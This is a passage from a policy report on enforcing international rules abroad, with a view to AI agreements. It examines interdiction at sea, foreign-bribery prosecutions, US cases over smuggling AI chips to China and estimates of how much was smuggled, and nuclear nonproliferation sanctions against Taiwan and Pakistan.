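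More than 100 states have endorsed the initiative, including Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. China, India and Indonesia have opposed it. Endorsing states commit to share information, strengthen their own laws, search suspicious ships in their ports and waters, and seriously consider letting others board ships that fly their flag. These commitments are political, so a state that ignores them does not break a treaty. Endorsing states also hold joint exercises.

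The legal authority for each search still comes from an individual state. In port, that is the state that owns the port. On the high seas, it is normally the state where the ship is registered, although warships may check a ship that appears to have no nationality. The United States has made boarding agreements with 11 states, including Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, where many of the world's merchant ships are registered. Under Liberia's agreement, American officers may board if Liberia does not reply to a request within two hours.

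The initiative created no new power to board ships or seize cargo because its founders limited it to what national and international law already allowed. A new power would have required a treaty or a Security Council resolution, and China objected even to the milder version. The initiative would not have helped with the *So San*, because the Spanish navy had been able to board the ship but nobody had a legal ground for keeping the missiles. A country that stopped a shipment of AI chips in its port would also have no legal ground for keeping it unless its own law made the shipment illegal.

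The initiative has no secretariat and no public list of results, so nobody outside the participating governments can say how many cargoes it has stopped. The interception of the *BBC China*, its best-known supposed success, probably owed little to it. In December 2009 Thailand seized North Korean arms from an aircraft after an American tip, but it could rely on UN sanctions to do so. In 2011 a US destroyer asked to search the *Light*, a North Korean ship registered in Belize and suspected of taking missile technology to Myanmar. Belize agreed but the crew refused, and the ship turned back unsearched. The cargo didn't reach Myanmar on that voyage, though the US Navy might have achieved this without the initiative. The initiative's main benefit is probably that officials in different countries know whom to call and have rehearsed what to do.

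### Do prosecutions make other countries enforce?

The best statistical evidence on prosecutions abroad concerns bribery. The 1997 Anti-Bribery Convention of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, obliges members to make foreign bribery a crime. Members review one another's performance, but the treaty has no penalties for governments that fail to enforce it, and each is tempted to let its own exporters keep paying bribes. By the end of 2008, only ten of the 33 original signatories other than the United States had completed a case.

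American prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought 40 foreign-bribery cases from 1977 to 1996 and 428 over the next twenty years, according to Brewster. Seven of the ten largest penalties fell on foreign companies. Brewster argues that the 1997 anti-bribery treaty made the increase possible. Before then, strict enforcement would have handicapped American exporters against rivals free to bribe. Afterwards, prosecutors could charge those rivals too, and the rivals' governments had accepted the ban on foreign bribery and agreed to supply evidence. A corporate fraud law of 2002 also gave prosecutors new tools, so the treaty does not explain the whole increase. Even so, an AI agreement that sets no penalties could likewise make a great power more willing to impose its own.

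Kaczmarek and Newman (2011), in *The Long Arm of the Law*, asked whether American cases also pushed other governments to act. They tracked the original signatories from 1998 to 2008, recording when US authorities first acted against a company from each country and when that country first enforced its own bribery law. They used event history analysis, which estimates how likely an event is in each period for countries where it has not yet happened. After US authorities had acted against one of its companies, a country's odds of bringing its first case were about 21 times higher. They argued that a foreign prosecution alarms companies, wins support and money for local investigators, and embarrasses politicians who had ignored bribery.

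Acorn and Allen (2021), in *Transnational Legal Spillover*, repeated the test on 29 countries from 1999 to 2018, using official OECD records instead of unofficial reports. They counted later cases as well as the first, because a country that prosecutes once and then stops has hardly changed its policy. They also allowed for how much each country exported to corrupt places. Germany and Britain both began enforcing after American action, but both are large exporters whose companies were always likely to attract prosecutors at home and abroad.

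Their main model can be written, in simplified form, as

h = h₀ × e^(βF + γX)

Here h is a country's rate of enforcement at a given time, h₀ is the underlying rate for countries with a similar enforcement history, F is 1 if US authorities have acted against one of the country's companies and 0 otherwise, and X is the logarithm of the country's exports to corrupt countries. American action therefore multiplies the rate by e^β. The full model also includes factors such as income and trade.

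| Test | Estimated effect of US action on a country's enforcement |
|---|---|
| Kaczmarek and Newman, first case only | 21 times |
| Acorn and Allen, first case only | 4.5 times |
| Acorn and Allen, with later cases included | 2.9 times for the first case, 1.8 for later ones (not significant) |
| The same, allowing for exports to corrupt countries | 1.6 times for the first case, 1.2 for later ones (neither significant) |

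Exports to corrupt countries predicted enforcement much better. When they rose 2.7-fold, a country became about 1.7 times as likely to enforce.

This leaves little reason to believe the original figure, but it does not show that American action has no effect. With only 29 countries, the estimates are imprecise. The final figure for first cases is compatible with anything from a fall of almost half to a rise of more than fourfold. American prosecutions may well have prompted some first cases, but the evidence that they led to lasting enforcement is weak.

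American prosecutors also leave many foreign companies alone. Crippa examined 402 non-American companies involved in bribery cases, nearly all of which US authorities could in principle have pursued, and found that they had investigated about 38%. They investigated 73% of the 49 companies with a substantial American subsidiary, compared with 33% of the rest. Companies with such subsidiaries also tend to be larger. After adjusting for size, home country and other differences, Crippa estimates that having one raises the probability of an investigation from 0.33 to about 0.61, though the increase could plausibly be as small as 0.07 or as large as 0.49.

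Crippa's explanation is that a company with customers and staff in the United States has a reputation to protect there, so it cooperates and hands over the documents prosecutors need. If so, US prosecutors would find it much easier to penalise an AI developer with a large American business than one that does no business there.

### The 2025 pause

On 10 February 2025 President Trump halted new foreign-bribery investigations for 180 days and ordered a review of existing ones. In the White House's *Executive Order 14209* (2025), he argued that prosecutors had applied the FCPA too broadly and were obstructing American foreign policy. He did not need the consent of Congress or of the other members of the Anti-Bribery Convention. The convention forbids governments to let national economic interest influence these cases, but nobody could penalise the United States for doing so.

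The US Justice Department ended the pause on 9 June 2025, when it issued new guidelines telling prosecutors to concentrate on bribery that involved drug cartels, harmed American companies, threatened national security or was especially serious. Senior officials now had to approve new cases, which the department's fraud section could previously open itself, according to the Daily Journal. By then the department had closed nearly half of its open foreign-bribery cases, Intelligize's *DOJ Details New Approach for Enforcing Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* reports.

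Enforcement of US foreign-bribery law shrank but did not stop. In the second half of 2025 the Justice Department settled with two companies, indicted a third and won two trials, according to Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026). The judge later overturned the verdict in one of those trials, the Rovirosa case. McBride's *The State Of FCPA Enforcement* cites the department's own list, which showed one corporate case for 2026 by July. That case concerned Scoular, an American farm-supply company whose customs brokers had bribed Mexican officials, with some of the money reaching people linked to cartels. The SEC had brought no new foreign-bribery cases that year by mid-July.

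The department also tried to drop cases it had already brought. In May 2026 it asked a judge to dismiss charges against Gautam Adani, the Indian billionaire whom it had accused in 2024 of a $265 million bribery scheme. It argued that India could handle the matter better. Adani's lawyers had raised a possible $10 billion investment in the United States during settlement talks, but the department denied that this influenced its decision. The same month a judge granted its request to dismiss charges against two FIFA defendants whom a jury had convicted in 2023. Four others then asked the court to overturn their convictions.

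Prosecutors still bring cases that fit the new priorities or began long ago. WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement Of The Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the department announced its first charges under a 2023 law against foreign officials who take bribes. The defendant was a former Honduran consul general in Atlanta. The FCPA remains in force, so a later president could revive its enforcement. Rebuilding the staff would take longer because experienced prosecutors have continued to leave, though the department advertised for replacements in June.

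European governments may take over some of this enforcement. Kozlov (2026), in *Obstacles to Europe's Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement*, sees signs that they are willing to uphold the rules without the United States. In April 2026 the EU adopted common definitions of corruption offences and minimum standards for penalties. In May Britain's Serious Fraud Office reached its first deferred prosecution agreement since 2021, with the defence company Ultra Electronics, which was fined £10 million over alleged bribery in Oman and Algeria.

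## The test case of AI chip smuggling

The American controls on AI chips are the best available test of whether a great power can enforce an AI rule in other countries. But they are a national policy that no other government agreed to, and Epoch AI notes that selling the restricted chips isn't illegal inside China. The controls show how well American investigators can find and punish violators abroad. They are weak evidence of whether the United States would work as hard to enforce a shared rule that also bound its own companies. Other governments might also help more readily with a rule they had signed.

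The US Commerce Department has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the controls a year later. Until November 2026, exporters needed no licence to send the same chips to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. In most known smuggling schemes, a buyer claimed that the chips would stay in a permitted country, then sent them on to China.

### The prosecutions

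On 8 December 2025 prosecutors in Houston announced Operation Gatekeeper, which they called the first case of AI chip diversion to end in a conviction. Alan Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. The Wire China reports that Hsu bought the chips from the computer maker Lenovo and sent them through Singapore and Malaysia with false paperwork.

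Prosecutors estimated that about $50 million worth of the chips reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that the US attorney said investigators had kept roughly another $100 million worth from leaving the country. Investigators acted fairly quickly. Commerce Department agents stopped one shipment in Atlanta in February 2025, three months after Hsu's first delivery left for Singapore. That May, in a related investigation, an undercover agent watched workers relabel chips at a New Jersey warehouse, and agents seized more than $30 million worth the next day.

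In another case, the companies selling the equipment stopped the deal. Prosecutors allege that in October 2023 three men used the name of a Thai company to order 750 servers, 600 of them containing controlled chips, from a California supplier for about $170 million, intending to send them to China. During a compliance review in January 2024, the supplier noticed that one of the men ran a company in China and that nobody from the Thai company was on the emails. The chip maker then could not verify the Thai buyer, and the sale fell through, as did a second order, for 500 servers, that April. Prosecutors did not bring charges until March 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*.

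The largest case also became public that month. Prosecutors in New York charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro Computer; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that the three men directed a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of Super Micro's servers in 2024 and 2025. The servers went through Taiwan to the Southeast Asian company, which allegedly repacked them for China.

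The $2.5 billion is the value of the orders, not of the servers that reached China. Prosecutors allege that the buyer passed on most of what it ordered, but they give a figure for diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million of servers went to China. The defendants allegedly set out non-working replicas for a Super Micro audit in August 2025 and again for a Commerce Department inspection that December.

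Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in autumn 2026, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while Chang remains at large in Taiwan. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says the alleged conduct broke its own rules.

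On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles. The charges include conspiracy to violate export controls, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), and an FBI official alleged that Lui had sold servers to the Chinese government. Prosecutors say that he used false paperwork and shipped through Malaysia and Singapore. They also cite an email in which an associate told a Malaysian official that 27 servers sent to Kuala Lumpur had all gone on to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). No court has ruled on these allegations.

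The table adds a smaller case from Tampa, Florida, in which prosecutors accused four people of using a property company as a front.

| Case | Value | Scheme began | Charges public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper (Hsu) | $160 million, exported or attempted | October 2024 | December 2025 | 14 months |
| Tampa | $3.9 million in payments from China | 2023 | November 2025 | 2 to 3 years |
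| Thailand orders | $170 million for the first order, not completed | May 2023 | March 2026 | 34 months |
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion ordered, at least $510 million allegedly diverted | October 2023 | March 2026 | 29 months |
| Lui | More than $300 million | 2023 | October 2026 | about 3 years |

EconoTimes reports that the five cases have 14 defendants and that a court excluded key evidence in one. Conspiring to violate the export control law carries up to 20 years in prison, but sentences can be far shorter. In a separate California case in June 2026, a judge sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

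### How much was caught, and how late

Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimate combines two methods, with more weight on the first. For the first, Epoch added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000, then discounted doubtful allegations and allowed for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, it estimated how many dealers were selling banned chips inside China and how many chips each one sold, which gave about 700,000.

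Other estimates are of a similar size and just as uncertain. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Smuggled chips would have supplied about 10% of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40% (CNAS, 2025).

In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis made a higher estimate, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. At a kilowatt per H100, that is about 1.5 million chips, close to the top of Epoch AI's range. SemiAnalysis has not published a breakdown, and its total may include chips that arrived in 2026.

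The next table compares the cases with Epoch AI's central estimate. It converts the dollar values of the seizures and the Lui case into numbers of chips using the price of Hsu's chips, about $28,000 each.

| What came to light | H100-equivalents | Relative to 660,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that agents seized in Operation Gatekeeper | about 1,800 | 0.3% |
| Chips that reached China, according to Hsu's plea deal | about 1,800 | 0.3% |
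| Chips allegedly diverted in US criminal cases | 44,000 to 156,000 | 7% to 24% |
| All public allegations, including press reports | about 282,000 | 43% |

The range for the criminal cases is wide because the lower figure includes only $510 million of the Super Micro orders, while the higher one includes them all. The last row includes about 111,000 H100-equivalents from Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia had found far fewer chips at Megaspeed's sites than Megaspeed had imported. Megaspeed denies sending any chips to China.

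These percentages are rough. They use the middle of Epoch AI's range, and at the ends of that range the criminal cases could cover as little as 3% of the smuggled chips or as much as 54%. The calculation is also partly circular, because the estimate of the total assumes a detection rate. Epoch AI took 25% as the most likely rate, partly from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. The estimate based on dealers is less affected by this problem and gives similar shares.

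The low seizure figure is more reliable. The chips seized in Operation Gatekeeper come to less than 1% of even the smallest total in Epoch AI's range. Agents may have made other seizures without announcing them, but these would have to be many times larger to raise that share much. Investigators have intercepted very little of the smuggling, though they have exposed a fair amount of it.

Smuggled chips are useful as soon as someone plugs them in. The 1,776 chips that Hsu smuggled could exceed a training cap of 10^25 calculations in under three months if one developer ran them together. Prosecutors announced the case about a year after his first delivery, the shortest delay of the five cases. Imprisoning smugglers may deter others, but it does not recover the chips or reverse any training already done.

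Part of the delay is probably due to a shortage of money and staff. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues export licences and investigates violations, had a budget of less than $200 million in 2025 and fewer than 600 employees to deal with controlled exports of every kind, from machine tools to aircraft parts. The orders in the Super Micro case alone were worth more than twelve times that budget. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) likewise describes an agency running on "a fraction of the money". But BIS gets help from the FBI, customs investigators and federal prosecutors, who worked on most of these cases.

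More staff would help most with inspections abroad, which are slow and need the host country's permission. They would do less to shorten the long wait between a suspicion and a charge that would hold up in court. Officials can act on a suspicion well before prosecutors can prove it, as long as the chips have not already shipped. In the Super Micro case, according to Epoch AI, BIS had put a hold on shipments to the Southeast Asian buyer long before the indictment.

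### Help from the transit countries

Taiwan has gone furthest. Its investigators searched premises and homes in a smuggling inquiry involving Super Micro staff. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the company cooperated. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung indicted nine people over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. They allege that 74 of the servers reached China and that the paperwork listed Japan as the destination. But Chang is still in Taiwan, which has no extradition treaty with the United States.

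In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud under its own law for allegedly deceiving server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* reports that Singapore has also investigated Megaspeed.

Malaysia has moved more slowly. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to re-export American AI chips. Its home minister has said that the authorities have been looking into alleged diversion since April 2025, according to a headline carried by HeadTopics' *Trump Administration Restricts Chip Exports to Overseas Data Centers*, but no prosecution is known to have followed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If Malaysia enforces this, inspectors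 could compare the chips a company imported with those it is running, which would expose the simplest kind of diversion.

Thailand has taken the least public action. The men behind the $170 million order used a Thai company's name, and the buyer in the Super Micro case was reportedly Thai, but neither case has led to a prosecution in Thailand. Data centres full of American chips are a large investment for countries like Thailand and Malaysia, and until recently neither country faced any consequences for asking few questions about them.

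### The rules kept changing

On the day prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper, President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China. Some of Hsu's chips were H200s. The US attorney in Houston had just told reporters that such chips could help design weapons and operate drones. A government can legally license a sale and still punish people who make it without a licence, but doing both makes it harder to persuade Malaysia or Thailand that their police should spend time keeping these chips out of China.

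An earlier reversal involved the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with previous rules. The Commerce Department restricted it in April 2025 and relented in July. Between those dates, smugglers took more than $1 billion of AI chips to China, according to a Financial Times investigation cited by Epoch AI.

The H200 decision has so far changed the law more than it has changed the supply of chips. On 13 January 2026 BIS said it would consider applications case by case, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. The conditions included independent checks and protection of supplies for American customers. The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) reports that the US government also takes a 25% cut, and that the Chinese government has reportedly been reluctant to let companies buy. On 20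 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "paucity of orders", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Chinese companies also had a legal alternative to smuggling. The controls restricted where chips could be shipped but not who could use them, so a developer in Shenzhen could rent chips in Malaysia over the internet. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* puts such rentals at about two-fifths of China's AI computing power, which would make them a bigger source than smuggling.

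On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre to get a licence if they know that it will give a company headquartered in China, or in about twenty other restricted countries, access to more computing power than the equivalent of about 750 H100s. This limit applies across linked sites. Suppliers must find out who owns the data centre's customers. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

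The limit is less than a tenth of the size at which satellites can reliably find a data centre, so the rule depends almost entirely on customer records. The rule covers indirect access, but a Chinese company renting through a string of intermediaries would be hard to spot in those records.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and reports regularly. The transit countries now have a direct reason to help, because when BIS reviews an application it will consider how well the country enforces its own export controls and how far it cooperates. Countries that tolerate evasion could also face restrictions on their exports to the United States, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*.

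Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on technology controls, told ChinaTalk that the rule was real progress but had a huge gap. It doesn't apply inside the United States, so Chinese companies could rent chips in Virginia instead of Malaysia. McGuire also expects smugglers to move to countries that are not on the list. Some may already be using such countries. C4ADS, an American research group that studies trade records, had already found 50 suspicious shipments, worth a total of $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. The rule's new licence requirement covers Malaysia but not Vietnam or India.

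A scandal may have sped up the rule. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports linking him to a former Megaspeed executive, but returned by the end of the month. Commerce officials had faced criticism for doing nothing about Megaspeed, which had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). When the department announced the rule, it unusually credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it.

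### Does the enforcement work?

After the Super Micro indictment, Nvidia told reporters that the enforcement mechanisms were "rigorous and effective", the Associated Press reported. The company also argues that smuggled chips are a bad investment, because data centres are complex and it will not repair or support restricted products (Maruccia, 2025, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*). It has called some smuggling claims "far-fetched".

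Nvidia has an interest in this answer. It sells the chips, lobbied against the November rule, and would lose customers if enforcement were stricter. The point about repairs is reasonable for a company that wants a large and reliable data centre, but buyers still paid for hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips.

There is better evidence for Nvidia's position. Smuggled chips sell in China for roughly one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, so the controls make them more expensive. Suppliers' own checks stopped the $170 million order before any servers were shipped. Sun's testimony could lead prosecutors to others, and Epoch AI thinks the recent cases may already have reduced smuggling. No one knows how many would-be smugglers gave up without trying, or how many more chips China would have bought without the controls.

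But the high price is also the smuggler's profit. On $50 million of chips, a smuggler and the dealers could share $25 million to $50 million. A modest chance of charges two or three years later, with a possible sentence of about a year, is little deterrent against that much money. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, was struck that Hsu had operated from inside the United States, where the police are most active, and asked how many similar schemes there were.

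McGuire complains of a lack of political will, saying that the Trump administration had not been enforcing the anti-smuggling rules it inherited. That is too strong for the prosecutors, who brought all five of these cases under Trump, but it fits the Commerce Department better. The department never enforced the January 2025 rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world, and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

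On this evidence, the United States can make an AI rule harder to break in other countries and can sometimes punish the people who break it, but it has not stopped a rich and determined buyer from getting a large supply of chips. This level of enforcement may be enough for a rule meant to slow a rival down, but it would not be enough for one meant to prevent even a single dangerous training run.

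China's leading developers have still kept access to the best American chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, examined the published weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of several Chinese models. He found signs that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4 had trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. The weights carry traces of the type of chip but not its location. If the developers rented their chips in Malaysia or Thailand before November 2026, they may have broken no rule.

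## Diplomatic pressure and the threat of sanctions

States can prosecute smugglers, but they have to persuade other governments to stop breaking rules or letting their companies break them. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from American efforts to stop other countries building nuclear weapons. The NPT does not mention sanctions, as Paul notes in *Strengthening the non-proliferation regime*, and since the 1970s the countries that supply nuclear technology have imposed their own.

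### From a quiet warning to sanctions

Pressure usually starts with a private warning, in which an envoy tells the government what the accusing state knows and what it wants stopped. Because the warning is private, the government can back down without admitting anything. The warning is most convincing when it includes a detail that only good intelligence could supply. George Tenet used the CIA's blueprints in this way when he confronted Pakistan's president about Khan.

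If that fails, the accuser attaches conditions to something the target already receives, such as aid, weapons, reactor fuel, trade or military protection. This works only if the target believes that the accuser would give up the relationship. A law that requires a cut-off helps, because it leaves a president less room to back down. The target also has to believe, as Qaddafi eventually did, that complying will end the pressure. CNAS (2019) argues that the United States has become bad at convincing targets of this. Iraq dismantled its banned weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, but the sanctions stayed and the United States later invaded.

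The accuser also looks for allies, mainly so that the target cannot replace lost supplies elsewhere. Joint pressure becomes credible when another supplier cancels an order. A public accusation tends to come later because it is hard to take back. It commits the accuser to act, but it also makes giving in more humiliating for the target, and other governments have to find the evidence convincing.

Sanctions are the last step. They do more damage when the target trades heavily with the countries imposing them. Research on sanctions of all kinds finds that they succeed more often when the costs are severe and international institutions take part. Few cases follow this order exactly, and some governments go through the early steps several times.

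### Taiwan gives way three times

Taiwan relied on the United States for most of its weapons, a defence treaty against China, and the fuel its nuclear power stations would need. In the early 1970s it wanted to buy a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. It already had a Canadian research reactor similar to the one that made the plutonium for India's 1974 test. American diplomats objected privately. A US embassy cable of 23 November 1973, cited in Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), reported that the foreign minister had reaffirmed Taiwan's decision not to acquire the plant.

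Smaller-scale work continued. By the summer of 1976 American officials suspected that Taiwan was secretly reprocessing fuel, and newspapers reported this in August. In September the premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, promised that Taiwan would do no reprocessing. American experts then went to check. In spring 1977 the United States demanded that Taiwan dismantle its reprocessing laboratory and shut down the research reactor, and made clear that refusal would put nuclear fuel supplies and wider relations at risk. Taiwan complied, though it later restarted the reactor.

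The last round of pressure came in January 1988, when the CIA's source Chang Hsien-yi left Taiwan with proof that weapons research had resumed. Chiang, by then president, died that month. American officials pressed his successor, Lee Teng-hui, to close the reactor permanently. Taiwan closed it and gave up the heavy water the reactor needed to run.

Taiwan never built a bomb, so American pressure counts as a success. But it took about fifteen years. Taiwan did not keep its promises on its own, so American officials had to keep checking, and in the end they needed an agent inside the programme.

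### Pakistan waits for a better moment

Pakistan began its nuclear weapons programme in 1972, after losing a war to India, and India's test two years later made it more urgent. In 1976 US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger offered to sell Pakistan attack aircraft if it gave up a reprocessing plant it was buying from France. Pakistan refused. The United States suspended aid in 1977 and resumed it after France backed out of the sale in 1978. By then Khan was building an enrichment plant, another route to a bomb. In April 1979 President Jimmy Carter cut off aid again, under a 1976 law against states that imported enrichment technology without full inspections.

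That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan resistance. Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said of the American objection to Pakistan's nuclear programme, "we will now set that aside for the time being" (quoted in Maddux and Macdonald, *Article Review Forum 68*, 2017). Carter offered $400 million in aid, which Pakistan's ruler, Zia ul-Haq, dismissed as "peanuts". In 1981 Ronald Reagan's administration agreed to $3.2 billion over six years, and Congress waived the ban on aid.

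A 1985 law made further aid depend on the president certifying each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear weapon. Presidents kept certifying this until October 1990, by which time Soviet troops had left Afghanistan and Pakistan could assemble a bomb. President George H. W. Bush then stopped the aid. Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998.

The United States had the laws it needed and, briefly, the cooperation of France. But Pakistan wanted a bomb more than Taiwan did, had less to lose, and after 1979 could see that the Americans needed it at least as much as it needed them. In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), the political scientist Andrew Coe writes that the American inducements also failed because Pakistan expected to get them whether or not it stopped pursuing a bomb.

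### Why the threat works better than the penalty

Nicholas Miller argues that American sanctions have succeeded mostly by deterring countries from starting nuclear programmes. He found that sanctions stopped only three of 22 programmes already under way, or 14%, but that figure leaves out the countries that never started one because they feared sanctions.

The argument is that the threat of American sanctions first became credible in the mid-1970s, when Congress passed laws threatening to cut off aid to any state that took certain steps towards a bomb. Leaders who depended on the United States for trade, aid or troops could now see that they might lose a great deal by pursuing a weapons programme, so they did not start one. Sanctions were unlikely to deter the leaders who went ahead, because most of them had little to lose or wanted the bomb almost regardless of the consequences.

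A simple inequality captures this. Let B be the value that a leader places on having the bomb, q the probability that the leader gives to sanctions, and C the damage the leader expects from them. The leader starts a programme only if

B > qC

Once sanctions arrive, their probability no longer matters. If C* is the damage they really do, the leader stops only if B is below C*. Imposed sanctions can therefore work only on leaders for whom

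qC < B < C*

When leaders are nearly certain of sanctions and judge the damage correctly, hardly anyone falls in that range.

Suppose 20 governments want nuclear weapons. Fourteen depend on the United States and never start a program because they fear sanctions. The other six start one, and sanctions stop one of them. Someone who studies only the imposed sanctions will see a success rate of 17%, although the policy stopped 15 of the 20 governments.

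The inequality also implies that imposed sanctions can succeed if the leader set q too low or if the damage turns out larger than expected. Miller's dissertation, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, uses Taiwan and Pakistan to argue that a credible threat can halt a programme if the country is dependent and had underestimated the chance of sanctions. Taiwan and South Korea both started their programmes before Congress acted. Damage can exceed expectations when many countries impose penalties at once, as they did on Iraq and, for a time, Iran.

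Miller tested the argument on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 and found that, after 1976, those more dependent on the United States were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Consistent with this, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did in the decades that followed, according to the Brown University profile *Nicholas Miller*. Miller also points out that no country firmly aligned with the United States has started one since the late 1970s.

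### What the reviewers doubted

Four scholars reviewed the book that grew out of this research, *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), for the same roundtable. All admired it, but they questioned how much of the change sanctions caused.

Matthew Fuhrmann pointed out that the NPT came into force in 1970, only a few years before the sanctions laws, so a statistical test comparing the periods before and after 1976 may attribute some of the treaty's effect to the laws. Julia Macdonald raised a similar problem with the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries agreed in the mid-1970s to restrict sales of sensitive equipment. Miller replied that the treaty alone was not enough, since Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976. The suppliers' rules applied to everyone, so they cannot easily explain why America's friends in particular stopped trying.

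Macdonald also noted that the book infers what foreign leaders believed mainly from what they did. Taiwan may have taken the early American threats seriously but carried on because it feared that the United States would abandon it anyway, or thought it could keep the work secret. Miller accepted this criticism and blamed a shortage of declassified documents.

The historian Jayita Sarkar was the most sceptical. She listed exceptions the United States had made for India, Pakistan and others, and argued that it was losing economic power in the 1970s and could not do much to its allies. She thought the sanctions laws calmed critics in Congress but "in reality did little". Miller conceded the exceptions but noted that European allies had exported enrichment or reprocessing technology to seven countries before 1980, including Pakistan, Iraq and Taiwan, and that no clear case of a government-backed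 export followed.

Miller's measure of dependence includes the presence of American troops, and a country that hosts them has less need for its own bomb. Some of the restraint that looks like fear of sanctions may therefore come from American protection. Protection can't be the whole explanation, because South Korea hosted American troops and still had a weapons programme in the early 1970s. The threat of sanctions probably deterred several dependent states, though nobody can say how many.

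The finding is encouraging for AI standards in countries that need American chips or protection, but it offers little evidence about China, the country most able to break a rule on advanced AI.

### Did the superpowers collude?

Miller's account is mainly about one great power, but Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that enforcing nonproliferation required two. Scholars had tended to see the NPT either as a grand bargain that most states accept because they gain from it, or as a cartel in which the nuclear powers keep everyone else out. Coe and Vaynman combine these views. Coercion takes so much effort that the superpowers can sustain it only if most states comply willingly, but widespread restraint also requires the superpowers to force the remaining few to comply.

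On this theory, the superpowers cooperated because each had learned that nuclear-armed allies are harder to control. The United States might have preferred that only its own allies, and not the Soviet Union's, had nuclear weapons. But if it armed its allies, the Soviet Union would do the same, and both would lose influence over their allies without gaining an advantage over the other.

Some invented numbers show why this kind of deal can hold between enemies. Say each superpower gets 3 points a year if both restrain their allies and 2 if neither does. If only one restrains its allies, it gets 1 and the other gets 4. A superpower that cheats gains one point in the first year, then loses one point every year after the other retaliates. If it values next year's points at a fraction δ of this year's, restraint pays when

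3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 4 + 2δ / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ ½. Both therefore have to care about the future, and each must be able to see when the other cheats.

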